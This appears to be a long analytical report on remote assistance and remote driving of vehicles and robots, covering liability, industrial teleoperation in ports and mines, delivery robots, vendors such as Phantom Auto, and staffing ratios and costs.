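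**A remote assistant gives a wrong answer.** A worker beside a truck is directing traffic. The car's automated driving system (ADS) prompts a remote assistant to say whether the worker is waving the car through. The assistant wrongly answers yes, and a cyclist appears from behind a parked van too late for the car to stop.

The cyclist could argue that the assistant was negligent. People generally have to take reasonable care when their actions create a risk of physical injury, and an assistant can owe that duty without being a driver. The assistant might reply that the picture was unclear, or that the ADS made the final decision. The second argument is weak if the company designed the car to rely on the assistant's answer.

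The cyclist would more likely sue the assistant's employer, which has more money. Employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. But California also allows assistants to be contractors, and a company is not automatically liable for an independent contractor's negligence. The cyclist could still hold the company liable by showing that the company itself was careless, perhaps because it trained assistants badly or asked them ambiguous questions.

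The ADS developer could be liable for a defective design if one wrong answer from a remote assistant was enough to send the car into oncoming traffic. Waymo runs its own service with its own ADS, so claims against the operator and the ADS developer would both be against Waymo. The network provider would not be liable, because the message arrived intact.

The cyclist's case would be simpler in Germany, where the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it at its own expense, is liable even without fault. The technical supervisor could be liable too, but the cyclist would have to prove negligence. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first when an officially recognized automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

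**A remote driver misjudges the gap.** The car has no ADS. The remote driver sees the cyclist on the screen, thinks there is time to pass the truck, and pulls out.

A crash during remote driving is the case closest to an ordinary crash. The remote driver owes other road users a driver's duty of care, and the employer is liable for the driver's negligence. The main dispute would be over the video delay, which can make a cyclist look farther away than they are. If the equipment made a dangerous gap look safe, the remote driver may have acted reasonably, and more of the blame would fall on the company that built or approved the system.

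Holding the car's original manufacturer liable would be difficult if another company had added the remote controls. Nevada expressly protects the original manufacturer when someone else converts its car into an autonomous vehicle, unless the defect was there when the car was made. The chapter of Nevada law that probably covers Vay has no such clause, but an injured cyclist would still have to link the injury to something the manufacturer did.

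German law makes it easier to hold a remote driver liable than a technical supervisor. According to *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, an explanation by the law firm CMS, the operator of the remote driving system counts as the vehicle's keeper and is liable without fault, while the remote driver has the same liability as any other driver. The law presumes that a driver was at fault, so the remote driver would have to prove otherwise. A technical supervisor faces no such presumption, which is perhaps the clearest legal difference between the two roles.

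**The network fails.** The remote driver pulls out when the oncoming lane is clear, but the connection drops when the car is halfway past the truck. The car brakes to a stop in that lane, and the cyclist comes round a bend and hits it.

The remote driver could not have steered the car out of the way, so they would probably not be negligent. They could be if they had ignored a warning about the connection or had been driving too fast for the connection's delay. Under the German ordinance, the remote driver may still count as the driver at that moment because they were supposed to be steering, but they could rebut the presumption of fault by showing that the failure was beyond their control.

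The employer has a much weaker excuse. Mobile connections fail often enough that a remote driving company has to plan for failures, and a cyclist could argue that the company should never have allowed this maneuver with a car that could only stop in its lane. Nevada's requirement for a minimal risk condition would help the cyclist if a court decided that the middle of an oncoming lane was not a reasonably safe place to stop. The company that designed the automatic stop could be liable for the same reason.

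The German keeper would again be liable without fault. The legal exception for *höhere Gewalt*, or force majeure, would probably not apply, because a lost connection is a known risk of remote driving and the ordinance requires the car to handle one.

The network provider is the hardest party to hold liable. Its contract with the remote driving company probably limits its liability for outages, and the cyclist has no contract with it. American courts have sometimes refused to extend a utility's liability to people who were not its customers. In 1985, New York's highest court rejected a claim against the electricity company Con Edison by a tenant who fell on dark stairs during a blackout, because his landlord was the customer for the lighting there. A network provider would probably cite that decision, although it did not concern mobile networks and does not bind courts outside New York. The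 cyclist would have a better chance if the provider had promised a special service for remote driving and then run it carelessly.

The Law Commission proposed that remote drivers should not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection, and that victims of remote driving should receive compensation without having to prove fault. Britain has not enacted these proposals.

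### Should an assistant have a driver's duties?

The California DMV first proposed individual permits for both remote drivers and remote assistants. It dropped the permits for assistants after commenters objected that assistants perform neither the driving task nor the fallback. The DMV explained that a permit is mainly a way to check someone's driving record, which matters less for a person who doesn't drive, and that assistants may change jobs so often that individual permits would burden the industry.

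The argument about driving records is reasonable, because a speeding ticket reveals little about whether someone can interpret a camera image. The argument about turnover is weaker, because a workforce that changes quickly may need more outside checks on its competence. The department kept the training and certification requirements, but the companies do the training and certifying themselves.

California follows SAE's definitions, which are unclear about how to treat assistants who classify objects. Read literally, they imply that an assistant who tells a waiting car that a school bus has no active signals is a remote driver, because the assistant has performed part of the driving task.

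A court would probably reject that reading, because the rules define a remote assistant separately, and that definition would mean little if providing any information made the assistant a driver. The rules' examples of remote driving are braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gears. California's definitions therefore largely settle the question for licensing purposes, but they do not prevent a court from finding that an assistant was careless.

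Those who favor stricter duties point to the effect of an assistant's answer. If a "No" sends a car past a school bus, a child in the road is in the same danger whether the assistant or the software pressed the accelerator. Koopman's complaint that the industry is avoiding the question of accountability has force here, because without a clear rule a company could say that its assistants only gave advice and that its ADS only relied on it.

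A driver's full duties would not suit a remote assistant. Making assistants responsible for everything that happens after they answer a vehicle's request for help would require more attention than the job allows. It could also turn a low-paid worker into what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," a person blamed for a system over which they had little control.

Koopman and the law professor William Widen have instead proposed that the law hold a "computer driver" to the standard of a careful human driver and make the manufacturer liable for its negligence. An injured person could then sue over how the car behaved, without having to find a defect in its software. This is not current law in California or Nevada.

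Their approach would work well for assistants if a company could not escape liability by blaming a wrong answer. The company would be liable because the car passed the bus, whether the mistake began with the software or with a person it chose to ask. The assistant would still have to take reasonable care in answering, which includes saying "I can't tell" when the picture is unclear.

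## Remote control in ports, mines, yards and on sidewalks

Some mines and container terminals ran heavy machines by remote control years before Vay delivered its first rental car. Canadian Mining Journal's *Advances in Automation* describes how, in the early 2000s, operators at the mining company Inco drove underground machines from a control room on the surface, using a joystick and foot pedals.

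Remote control is easier at these sites than on public roads because the machines move slowly and repeat the same short routes, and the company controls who enters and can build its own wireless network. The company also has a stronger reason to take the operator out of the machine. Underground, a driver works among dust, noise and loose rock, and everyone has to leave the area when a crew blasts. The equipment maker Sandvik says its remotely operated loaders can keep working while the area is cleared for a blast, and that the next shift can take over without traveling to the machine, according to Mining Magazine's *Sandvik adds AutoMine Tele-Remote*. Caterpillar's *Cat Command for Underground* says a mine also needs less ventilation and cooling if its operators work elsewhere. Both companies sell these systems, but their reasoning is sound, since a loader sits idle while its driver travels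 to it.

### A quay crane in Panama

MarineLink reports that the engineering company ABB piloted the first remotely controlled ship-to-shore crane in Panama in December 2010. Ship-to-shore cranes lift containers between a ship and the quay, and their operators normally work in a vibrating cabin high above the ground.

The crane belongs to Manzanillo International Terminal. *Remotely controlled quay cranes*, an article by ABB product manager Holmgren, describes a first phase in which the operator worked from a fixed cabin on the crane's leg with the help of cameras. The cabin gave operators a familiar place to learn to work from camera images. The remote station is in a control room in the terminal's office area.

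By 2012, ABB had orders from terminals in Rotterdam and Dubai for 41 more remotely operated cranes. Its software runs much of the loading and unloading, while people supervise from a control room. But moving the operators of ship-to-shore cranes to an office did little to reduce their number. ABB says each of these cranes usually still needs its own operator, because so many of its tasks require manual work.

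The Panama terminal has also automated some of its container stacking blocks. Cranes in the blocks often have to move one container to reach another, and nobody pays for the extra move. In Port Strategy's *Off the dock*, the terminal reports 2.7 unpaid moves for each paid one in its conventional blocks and two in its automated blocks. The difference may reflect better planning by the software or a different mix of containers, and it doesn't measure how well a person operates the quay crane from an office.

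### A container yard in New Jersey

A container terminal's storage yard is also a freight yard, where cranes transfer containers to trucks and trains. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, shows an employee remotely operating a rail-mounted gantry crane at a New Jersey terminal formerly known as GCT Bayonne. With semi-automated cranes, software moves the container most of the way and a person guides it through the "final inches." At one terminal that switched to remote gantry cranes, the operators now sit together in a temperature-controlled room in the main office.

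ABB says one person can supervise about 25 automated stacking cranes. That leaves at most 2.4 minutes an hour for each crane, so this ratio works only if the cranes rarely need intervention. A terminal that does more of the process manually needs more operators.

GAO also reports that an unnamed terminal had no injuries in the months after it adopted automated gantry cranes. It had previously had two or three a month, and some earlier ones had been fatal. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if injuries occurred at random at a rate of two a month, a three-month period would pass without one only about 1 time in 400. But the figures come from the terminal's operator, and GAO did not find enough data or published research to draw broad conclusions. The most likely cause is that fewer people were working near the machines, which would have reduced injuries regardless of the remote operators'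 skill.

Some of the people GAO interviewed said that remotely operated cranes were more productive, and others said they were less productive. Rain or fog can block a camera's view when a person in the crane could still see. Two terminal operators found that, contrary to their expectations, their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years.

Broader claims often come from people with a stake in the answer. ABB's head of port sales puts the average productivity gain from remote supervision at 25%, while Siemens, a competitor, promises only productivity "comparable" to that of a crane with a cabin. APM Research Lab cites a survey in which automated ports had cut operating costs by 15 to 35% but their productivity had fallen by 7 to 15%. It also cites a study for the Pacific Maritime Association, an employers' group, in which automated terminals in Los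 Angeles and Long Beach processed containers twice as fast as conventional ones. UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023) found no unequivocal proof that automation is safer, cheaper or more productive, and reports a broad consensus that it could create immediate safety risks for workers. Most of these findings concern port automation in general, so they are even weaker evidence about remote control.

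### A loader at the Hemlo mine

At Hemlo, a Canadian gold mine, Barrick used loaders called Scooptrams, which scoop up broken rock, carry it through a tunnel and dump it. Each loader drove itself along the tunnel while an operator at a control station monitored it. The operator took over with joysticks to fill the bucket, which the loader could not yet do automatically, and to dump the rock.

According to Mining and Construction, an equipment maker's magazine, nobody entered the automated zone for about 16 hours at a time, until the loader needed fuel. That figure measures how long the mine kept people away from the machine, not how often they were injured. Barrick planned to have each operator run more than one loader, which suggests each ran only one at the time. It also planned to enlarge the automated zones as it finished the mine's wireless network.

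Mining and Construction describes a trial at another mine in which the loader also dumped its load without help and needed a person only to fill the bucket. A wireless network in the mine and a fiber-optic link above ground connected the loader to the control room.

### A person for the difficult part

Automation suits the trip through the tunnel because the walls don't move and the route hardly changes. A pile of blasted rock, however, changes shape with every scoop. Similarly, a truck waiting under a crane may be parked a little too far forward or at a slight angle. In both cases, the company automates the repeated trip and has a person handle the few moments that vary.

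Coupling is a comparable task for yard tractors, which shuttle trailers between parking spaces and loading docks. Software or a remote driver can reverse the tractor under a trailer, but with ordinary equipment someone on foot still has to connect the air hoses for the brakes. Kodiak also divides the work, with remote drivers moving its trucks in and out of customers' sites and the ADS driving the long stretch between them.

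People can also recover automated machines that get stuck. In ForConstructionPros' *Above-ground Operator Controls Wheel Loader in Underground Mine*, one of the people behind a remote loader test expects even fully automated machines to stop in a bad place sometimes. A person could then take control and move the machine somewhere safe. Tesla gives much the same reason for letting its staff drive stuck robotaxis.

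How many machines one person can run depends on how long each can work alone. At Inco, one operator could handle three drills when one was drilling, another was changing rods and the third was moving to its next position. This works well as long as a machine can safely wait. If two loaders need their buckets filled at once, one waits a minute and the mine loses only a little production.

### Delivery robots on public sidewalks

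Sidewalk delivery robots are about as slow as many industrial machines, but they travel among people who have not agreed to work near them. Coco Robotics began in Los Angeles in 2020 with people driving its robots. Its chief executive, Zach Rash, told Auto Futures that competitors had spent years and billions of dollars on automation without deploying many robots. Coco wanted to start delivering immediately and use data from its human pilots to improve its software.

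In April 2025, remote pilots still watched the camera feeds from Coco's delivery robots and took control at places such as busy intersections (Buntz, 2025, *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery*). Zach Rash, Coco's CEO, wanted interventions to become rare enough for one person to oversee ten or more robots safely (Asplund, *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*).

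In February, Coco Robotics (2026) announced a new model, Coco 2, as its shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy." Jones (2026) writes in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* that the robot can use streets and bike lanes where the law allows, at up to 13 mph. It does not rely on remote drivers, although human workers still help track congested areas.

A month later, on March 24, a Coco robot in Chicago crashed into the glass of a bus shelter. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) quotes Coco's explanation that dull light made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had decided to go around a post by way of the shelter. It is unclear whether the operator was steering or had only chosen the route, and whether the robot was a Coco 2. Either way, people were still deciding where some of Coco's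 robots went. The robot's sensors had missed the glass, so they gave it no basis for overriding the operator's decision.

Two days earlier, a robot from Serve Robotics had gone through the glass of another Chicago bus shelter. Serve blamed the simultaneous failure of three sensors and changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters, which works only if the robots can locate them. Coco instead gave its remote operators more training and told them never to send a robot through a shelter, a rule that every operator has to remember.

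Starship Technologies began using people mainly for exceptions much earlier. The company's *7 million deliveries and counting* says that its robots have operated at Level 4 since 2018, with remote assistants on standby. By April 2026, Starship had more than 3,000 robots, which crossed roads over 125,000 times a day "without active human supervision," according to its *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026). Many worked on American university campuses, which have less traffic than most city centers. In June, however, Starship decided to move its 1,200 campus robots to cities, King (2026) reports in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*.

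The two services have therefore become more alike, although people controlled Coco's robots until more recently. Baemin, a South Korean food delivery platform, gives the clearest account of such a change. In an early service in a park, each robot had one remote operator and one on-site operator, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now Baemin Robots Deliver Even in Parks*. When Baemin began a service in Seoul in February 2025, a remote operator could oversee two or three robots.

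Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that one operator could oversee more than 20 delivery robots by December 2026. Interventions per delivery had fallen to about an eighth of their original level. Baemin also stopped asking operators to watch every robot continuously, and now sends them a specific task when a robot needs help. Each operator can therefore oversee more robots partly because the robots improved and partly because Baemin gave up constant observation, which might have caught problems that a robot did not report.

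Baemin's 99.2% is a share of distance. At the current 7,000 kilometers a month, the remaining 0.8% would be about 56 kilometers with a person involved. Starship claims "over 99% autonomy" without explaining what the figure measures. If 1% of its road crossings needed a person, its staff would handle 1,250 crossings a day. Such figures can also leave out people who are not at a remote desk, if they count only remote interventions. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes fieldwork in which employees on foot quietly followed delivery robots that appeared to be traveling alone.

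### Changing one condition at a time

Ports, mines and sidewalks differ from city streets in several ways, so the success of remote control in one place does not show that it would work in another.

| | Terminal crane | Underground loader | Delivery robot | Vay rental car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, often on rails | Low gear | Up to 13 mph for Coco 2 on streets | Up to 26 mph in late 2024 |
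| People nearby | Workers and truck drivers | Nobody in the automated zone | The public | The public |
| Network | Usually the site's own | The mine's own | Usually a public mobile network | Public mobile networks |
| Effect of stopping | Work waits | Work waits | Can block a sidewalk or crossing | Can block traffic or cause a rear-end collision |

With a 300-millisecond delay, a one-second reaction and firm braking at 6.5 m/s², a remotely driven loader in an empty tunnel would need about 4 meters to stop from 10 km/h and about 33 meters from 50 km/h. At the higher speed, the mine would need a much longer clear stretch ahead of the loader, and the loader would need better steering. Early remote loaders stayed in first gear partly because their steering responded slowly, and improved controls later let them use second. Higher speed makes remote driving harder, but a company that controls the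 whole tunnel can deal with much of the difficulty.

Adding a bystander at the original speed weakens the safety case more. The mine keeps people safe by keeping them out, so neither the loader nor its operator has to detect someone stepping from behind a pillar. A public road has no such barrier. Taking the driver out of a car protects the driver, who already had a seat belt and airbags, but pedestrians and cyclists are still on the road with the car. The fall in injuries that GAO reports is therefore poor evidence that remote driving would be safe on a street.

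Delivery robots provide more relevant evidence, but they are much lighter than cars. South Korean rules limit outdoor robots heavier than 100 kg to 10 km/h and let lighter ones reach 15 km/h, according to *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상* (전, 2026). A 100-kg robot at 15 km/h has about 870 joules of kinetic energy, *mv*²/2. A two-ton car at 30 mph has about 180,000 joules, roughly 200 times as much. Even at the robot's speed, the car would have 20 times the energy because of its greater mass. Nobody was hurt in the two Chicago shelter crashes, but a car crashing the same way could have killed someone waiting for a bus.

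A poor network by itself is mostly a commercial problem for a mine, because a loader that loses its connection stops in an empty tunnel and delays production. The mine can also add antennas, and it knows how many machines share the network. Vay has less control. It checks coverage before it adds streets, but it cannot stop a crowd from congesting the mobile network.

A lost connection becomes dangerous when the vehicle has nowhere safe to stop, which can happen even at walking pace. On August 31, 2026, several Coco robots leaving their station in Chicago rerouted at the same time and clustered on a sidewalk. The company called this a deployment error, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A runner could go around the robots, but someone in a wheelchair might have had to use the road. A robot that stops in a crosswalk is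 in more danger itself, and one that stops in a bike lane can make a cyclist crash. Coco 2 gains speed by moving from sidewalks into streets and bike lanes, but it loses some of the places where a delivery robot could safely stop and wait for help.

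## Remote driving vendors, Phantom Auto and staff per vehicle

A company that wants to assist or drive vehicles remotely can buy much of what it needs. Coco and Serve, whose robots crashed into the Chicago bus shelters, have both been customers of DriveU.auto, an Israeli company whose software connects a vehicle to a remote operator. Other vendors sell operator workstations, equipment that lets a vehicle accept remote commands, or the services of trained staff.

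### What vendors sell

Connection software compresses the video from a vehicle's cameras, sends it over several mobile networks at once and carries commands back. *Superior Connectivity for Teleoperation of Robots & Autonomous Vehicles* (Elinav, 2025), a presentation by a DriveU.auto vice president, reports that customers used the company's software for more than 140 hours a day. That equals about six people connected around the clock, so the business was still small.

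An operator station has screens and controls, and a vehicle kit lets remote commands reach the steering and brakes. An automated vehicle usually needs less of the kit because its ADS already controls both electronically.

Some companies supply staff as well as technology. Waymo uses outside vendors to help oversee its remote assistants in the Philippines, according to McNamara. Vay employs the remote drivers who deliver its rental cars, but it supplies only the technology for Kodiak's trucks.

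| Firm | What it sells | Customers | Advice or direct control | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveU.auto | Connection software | EasyMile (shuttles), Gatik (trucks), DENSO (car parts), Coco, Serve, unnamed robotaxi companies | Both | January 2025 |
| Ottopia | Software, operator stations, vehicle kits | Motional in 2021; military buyers more recently | Both | February 2025 |
| Voysys | Video and connection software | Serve, Maniro AI (robots), a European maker of commercial vehicles, a trucking company | Remote monitoring and direct control | September 2025 |
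| Vay | Desks and communications software; its own staffed car deliveries | Kodiak, Ush, rental customers | Direct control | 2026 |
| Uber | Fleet monitoring, rider and field support; a remote assistance platform in development | Robotaxi companies | Advice | February 2026 |

Uber's offer is the broadest. It includes live support for riders and a planned console for remote assistants (ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International), as well as help with cleaning and lost items (Future Transport-News, *Uber launches autonomous vehicle services platform*). Kodiak's use of Vay's technology is more specialized. The two companies began working together in 2024, when Kodiak's trucks started driverless deliveries for Atlas Energy Solutions (Korosec, 2025, *Kodiak is using Vay’s remote driving tech in its self-driving trucks*).

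A customer can leave out functions that a vendor offers, so a vendor's product list does not show how the customer uses the product. AutoTechInsight's *Ottopia launches ‘Advanced Teleoperation’ platform; enters collaboration with Denso* describes a platform for both direct and indirect control. Motional chose Ottopia's technology for remote assistance in 2021 and developed its own interface, according to AutoFutures' *Hyundai-Backed Motional Chooses Ottopia To Enable Teleoperation Of Mass Robotaxi Fleets* (2021). Five years later, Motional told Senator Markey that its ADS cannot hand over driving to a remote person. Ottopia has since turned to defense, and Parsers VC lists a 2025 announcement of a kit that converts a military truck to run without a driver aboard.

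DriveU.auto also sells to both kinds of customer. Robotics 24/7's *Teraki Integrates DriveU.auto Connectivity Platform for Remote Control of Delivery Robots* reports that DriveU.auto's software supports remote driving as well as high-level commands. Elinav describes an automated truck that receives several forms of remote help on one trip. A person reverses it at a logistics center and later prompts it to merge onto a highway. If something unexpected blocks the road, the person guides the truck with waypoints. The person also helps it enter an intersection and supervises it in a school zone, where the example assumes regulations require supervision.

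Elinav's sample delays range from 100 milliseconds for direct driving to 300 for supervision, which fits the greater urgency of a steering command. His division of responsibility is harder to accept, because he makes the vehicle responsible for safety in every mode except the most direct one, including two in which he describes the person's role as "remote drive." A remote driver still has a driver's duties even when software checks their commands.

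### Phantom Auto's start on public roads

Phantom Auto was one of the best-known companies to sell remote driving to other businesses. Shai Magzimof and Elliot Katz founded it in 2017 and ran it together.

In January 2018, Phantom gave public demonstrations in Las Vegas during CES, a large technology trade show. *Why Self-Driving Car Companies Are Eyeing This Remote Driving Startup* (Korosec, 2018) describes a Lincoln sedan on the city's streets with a remote driver hundreds of miles away in Mountain View, California. The car used several 4G networks at once, and Phantom mapped their signal strength in advance. If every connection failed, the car would stop and turn on its hazard lights.

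Phantom intended its remote drivers to take over when an automated car could not handle roadworks, bad weather or an unusual hazard, not to prevent a crash at the last second. The company soon announced partnerships with the transit operator Transdev, the Swedish truck developer Einride and the carmaker NEVS. Korosec's sources said Phantom was also talking to Uber and its Chinese counterpart, Didi.

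Two events in early 2018 appeared to help Phantom. In March, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and other developers began to reconsider their safety precautions. In April, California allowed companies to test cars with nobody inside if a remote operator monitored them. But Katz acknowledged that the California rules did not require remote driving. The operator only had to monitor the car and be able to communicate with it and its passengers.

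This limited Phantom's market from the start. Waymo and Cruise, two leading robotaxi developers, already had people suggest paths to their cars. Katz argued that remote driving would still help when a car failed to follow the suggested path, and could even replace path suggestions. Tesla now uses direct control for much the same purpose, but it built its own remote operation instead of relying on a service like Phantom's.

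### From cars to forklifts

In 2019, Phantom began selling its system to warehouses and logistics companies. Nico writes in the startup newsletter *Drive from Home* that Phantom made the change after realizing that driverless vehicles would take many years to become common on public roads. The newsletter wrongly describes Vay as a taxi service, so its other details may also be unreliable, but this explanation is plausible because warehouses offer much the same advantages for remote control as ports and mines.

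Phantom's software could also operate robots, trucks, and tuggers (small tractors that pull carts around a site). According to Forkliftaction's *Phantom Auto halts operations* (2024), Phantom reached an agreement with the forklift maker Mitsubishi Logisnext Americas in May 2021. In France, the logistics company Geodis tested a remotely operated forklift with Phantom and the manufacturer Fenwick-Linde. The partners hoped to open warehouse work to people with physical disabilities and people who live far from a site.

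Remote operation could also reduce the time drivers spend waiting. Inside Logistics' *Phantom Auto shutting down* explains that an operator could switch from one forklift to another with a click, even in a different warehouse. One person can operate two forklifts if each is busy half the time and their busy periods never overlap. But a forklift in constant use needs a full-time driver, whether that person sits on it or in an office. The warehouse then pays for cameras, software and a network without employing fewer drivers, although it may find them easier to recruit.

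Phantom bought Voysys, a Swedish company that makes video software for remote operation, in 2022. Magzimof, quoted in AutoFutures, said the purchase would help Phantom keep delays short on unreliable networks. The companies also hoped to expand outside North America.

### Why Phantom closed

Phantom closed in March 2024. It had raised about $95 million and employed more than 100 people, according to CTech's *Remote driving startup Phantom Auto announces closure, lays off over 100 employees*. Magzimof blamed "market conditions and insufficient funding," among other factors. *Phantom Auto puts the brakes on its business* (Hall, 2024) reported that new funding had not come through. Nico similarly wrote that Phantom raised $25 million in 2023 but could not complete its next round. Investment in automated driving had been falling since 2021.

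These accounts explain why Phantom ran out of money, but not why it still depended on investors after seven years. Its revenue and the number of vehicles its customers operated each day would help explain that. Without those figures, the closure is weak evidence that remote driving failed technically, and better evidence that impressive demonstrations and well-known partners were not enough to support a company of Phantom's size.

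Voysys outlasted its owner, Phantom Auto. In its annual report for 2023, Voysys (2024) warned that Phantom's restructuring would reduce its sales and said it expected new owners in 2024. Serve Robotics (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had bought Voysys and Phantom's assets earlier that year for about $5.75 million, roughly 6% of what Phantom had raised.

Serve put the software into hundreds of its delivery robots. It said connections improved immediately, and it expected lower data costs. It kept Voysys as a separate business that sells to other companies. Voysys advertises a delay as low as 50 milliseconds from camera to screen, which doesn't include the time a command takes to reach the vehicle and move its wheels.

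Selling connection software may be an easier business to sustain than selling a complete remote driving system, because the software is useful for both advice and control. A delivery company still needs video when its staff switch from steering the robots to advising them. But vendors also risk losing customers that buy a supplier of their own. DriveU.auto listed Serve as a customer in January 2025, months before Serve announced that it was buying Voysys. The industry has continued to consolidate, and Self Driving Cars 360 reports that FORT Robotics has acquired Mapless AI, another company with remote driving technology.

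### How many cars one assistant can support

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. A Cruise spokesperson told CNBC that the company had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars in 2023.

Waymo counted its whole fleet, including cars that were charging or parked, whereas CNBC had asked Cruise about cars on the road. The two ratios therefore do not show that Waymo's assistants were more than twice as productive. If two-thirds of Waymo's cars were on the road at a given moment, each assistant on duty was supporting about 29 of those cars.

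The theoretical limit depends on the share of time that a car needs help. If that share is *f*, one person who is never idle can support an average of

*N* = 1 / *f*

cars. Cruise's cars were in remote sessions 2 to 4% of the time, so the limit was 25 to 50 cars. Breaks lower it. May Mobility's assistants get 80 minutes of breaks in a workday of eight and a quarter hours, and with that schedule the limit would fall to between 21 and 42.

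Cruise's actual ratio was lower still, at 15 to 20 cars per assistant. At that ratio, its assistants would have spent 30% to 80% of their time in sessions. Assistants need some idle time because several cars can need help at once. If one assistant supports 20 cars that each need help 3% of the time, two or more will need help at once about 12% of the time.

A large shared pool of assistants reduces this problem. The table shows how many assistants a company would need to help every car immediately 99% of the time, if each car needs help 3% of the time and requests are independent.

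| Cars | Average number needing help | Assistants needed | Cars per assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 3 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 3 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 43 | 23.3 |

A larger fleet can therefore have more cars per assistant even if each car needs just as much help. This is one reason a rising ratio is poor evidence of better software. Waymo's pool also serves several cities, so a new city does not have to start with its own small group of assistants.

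The calculation fails when one event affects many cars. During the San Francisco blackout, dark traffic lights prompted requests from cars across the city. If 200 of the 1,000 cars in the table needed help at once, the 43 assistants could respond to only about a fifth of them immediately. Waymo forecasts its staffing needs by city and time of day, but those forecasts are least useful in an unexpected emergency.

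Waymo's February ratio may already be out of date. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* in November that Waymo was expanding toward 20,000 vehicles. At one assistant for every 43 cars, that fleet would need about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because requests per mile have been falling.

### How many rentals one remote driver can handle

A remote driver can drive only one car at a time, so the number of rentals each can handle depends on how much of the driving Vay's customers do. Suppose a remote driver works seven hours, excluding breaks, and spends 15 minutes delivering each car and 15 minutes taking it away. With no wait between jobs, the driver can handle 14 rentals. The comparison below is with a service in which the remote driver also drives the customer.

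| Time the customer spends driving | Rentals per shift when the customer drives | Rentals per shift if the remote driver did all the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 14 | 9.3 |
| 1 hour | 14 | 4.7 |
| 3 hours | 14 | 2 |

Vay's arrangement triples the number of rentals per driver when the customer drives for an hour, and raises it by half when the customer drives for 15 minutes. If the customer parks the car at the end, the remote driver spends 15 minutes on the rental and could handle 28 in a shift. If the customer also picks up a parked car, the rental needs no remote driver.

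In practice, remote drivers probably handle fewer rentals than this. The Next Web reported up to 10 cars a day, which suggests longer drives or time spent waiting for customers. Las Vegas is also busier in the evening than in the morning, so Vay must either employ enough remote drivers for the busiest hours or make some customers wait.

Short rentals may not cover the cost of the remote driving. Assuming a remote driver costs $25 an hour in pay and overheads, half an hour spent delivering and collecting a car would cost $12.50 in labor alone. Vay charged $10.73 in November for a delivered car and a five-mile, 15-minute drive. If delivery and collection took five minutes each, the labor would cost about $4.20. Vay therefore has good reason to keep its cars close to its customers and to offer its best prices to people who pick up and park the cars themselves.

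### The staff outside the ratio

Waymo's 70 assistants are the people on duty at a given moment, not its total staff. Keeping one position filled for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for vacations and training. Seventy positions would need about 290 people, or one for every 10 cars.

Most of the other work takes place near the cars. McNamara lists mechanics, electricians, security guards, people who prepare the cars for passengers, and professional drivers who test the technology. None of them is among the 70. He presents them as evidence that Waymo creates local jobs, but they also add to the cost of running a robotaxi service. A taxi driver would normally refuel the car, notice a forgotten phone and clean the back seat. A robotaxi company has to pay someone else to do this.

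Cruise's experience suggests that other operations workers can greatly outnumber remote assistants. In 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle in San Francisco. If that figure counts everyone on the payroll, 20 cars would have had 30 workers. Keeping one assistant on duty for those cars around the clock takes about four employees, so assistants would have been roughly one in seven of the staff.

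A remote driving company needs many of the same workers. Vay also has to charge, clean and repair its cars, although its customers do some of the parking. Remote driving may save field staff a trip when a working car needs to be moved, but they still have to go to the car for physical repairs such as changing a tire.

A company can also raise its number of vehicles per assistant by employing too few people. In August 2026, Walford reported that Javier Medrano, a former operations manager in Tesla's autonomous vehicle testing program, had sued the company for wrongful termination and alleged severe understaffing at its Houston operation. This is one former employee's allegation, and it does not show how many remote staff Tesla had. Response times during busy periods would be better evidence of whether a company has enough staff than the average number of vehicles per assistant.

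### What each model costs

Waymo's 70 positions amount to about 11,800 hours of work a week, or 106 seconds for each of 400,000 rides, including idle time. Under the assumptions above, a delivered Vay rental takes 30 minutes of a remote driver's time, 17 times as much.

Waymo pays for this difference mainly in automation costs. Its cars need expensive sensors and computers, and the company has to develop the software and test every release. Vay's cars need much less equipment, but whenever the company moves one remotely, it has to pay for a person's full attention, continuous video and a fast connection.

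Driverless software can be expensive to develop. General Motors lost about $1.9 billion on Cruise in the first nine months of 2023, according to CNBC, which is as much every two weeks as Phantom Auto raised in seven years. Not all of that money went into the software. At $25 an hour, the full amount would have paid for 76 million hours of remote driving, enough to drive Cruise's 400 cars ten hours a day for about 52 years. At the same daily use, a fleet of 100,000 cars would use up those hours in 11 weeks.

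## Crews that recover stranded vehicles in person

When a driverless car stops because of a problem that remote staff cannot fix, such as a flat tire or a door that a passenger left open, someone has to go to it. That person may be a company employee, a tow truck driver, or a nearby police officer.

### Where remote help ends

A flat tire, a failed sensor or an empty battery can strand a car even when it gets remote advice. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

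An open door can also strand a car. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), written for police and firefighters dealing with its Jaguar cars, says the car will not drive itself if a door is open, an airbag has deployed, the car is in Park, or the parking brake is on. The door rule protects people getting in or out, but it also means a passenger can take a car out of service by forgetting to close a door.

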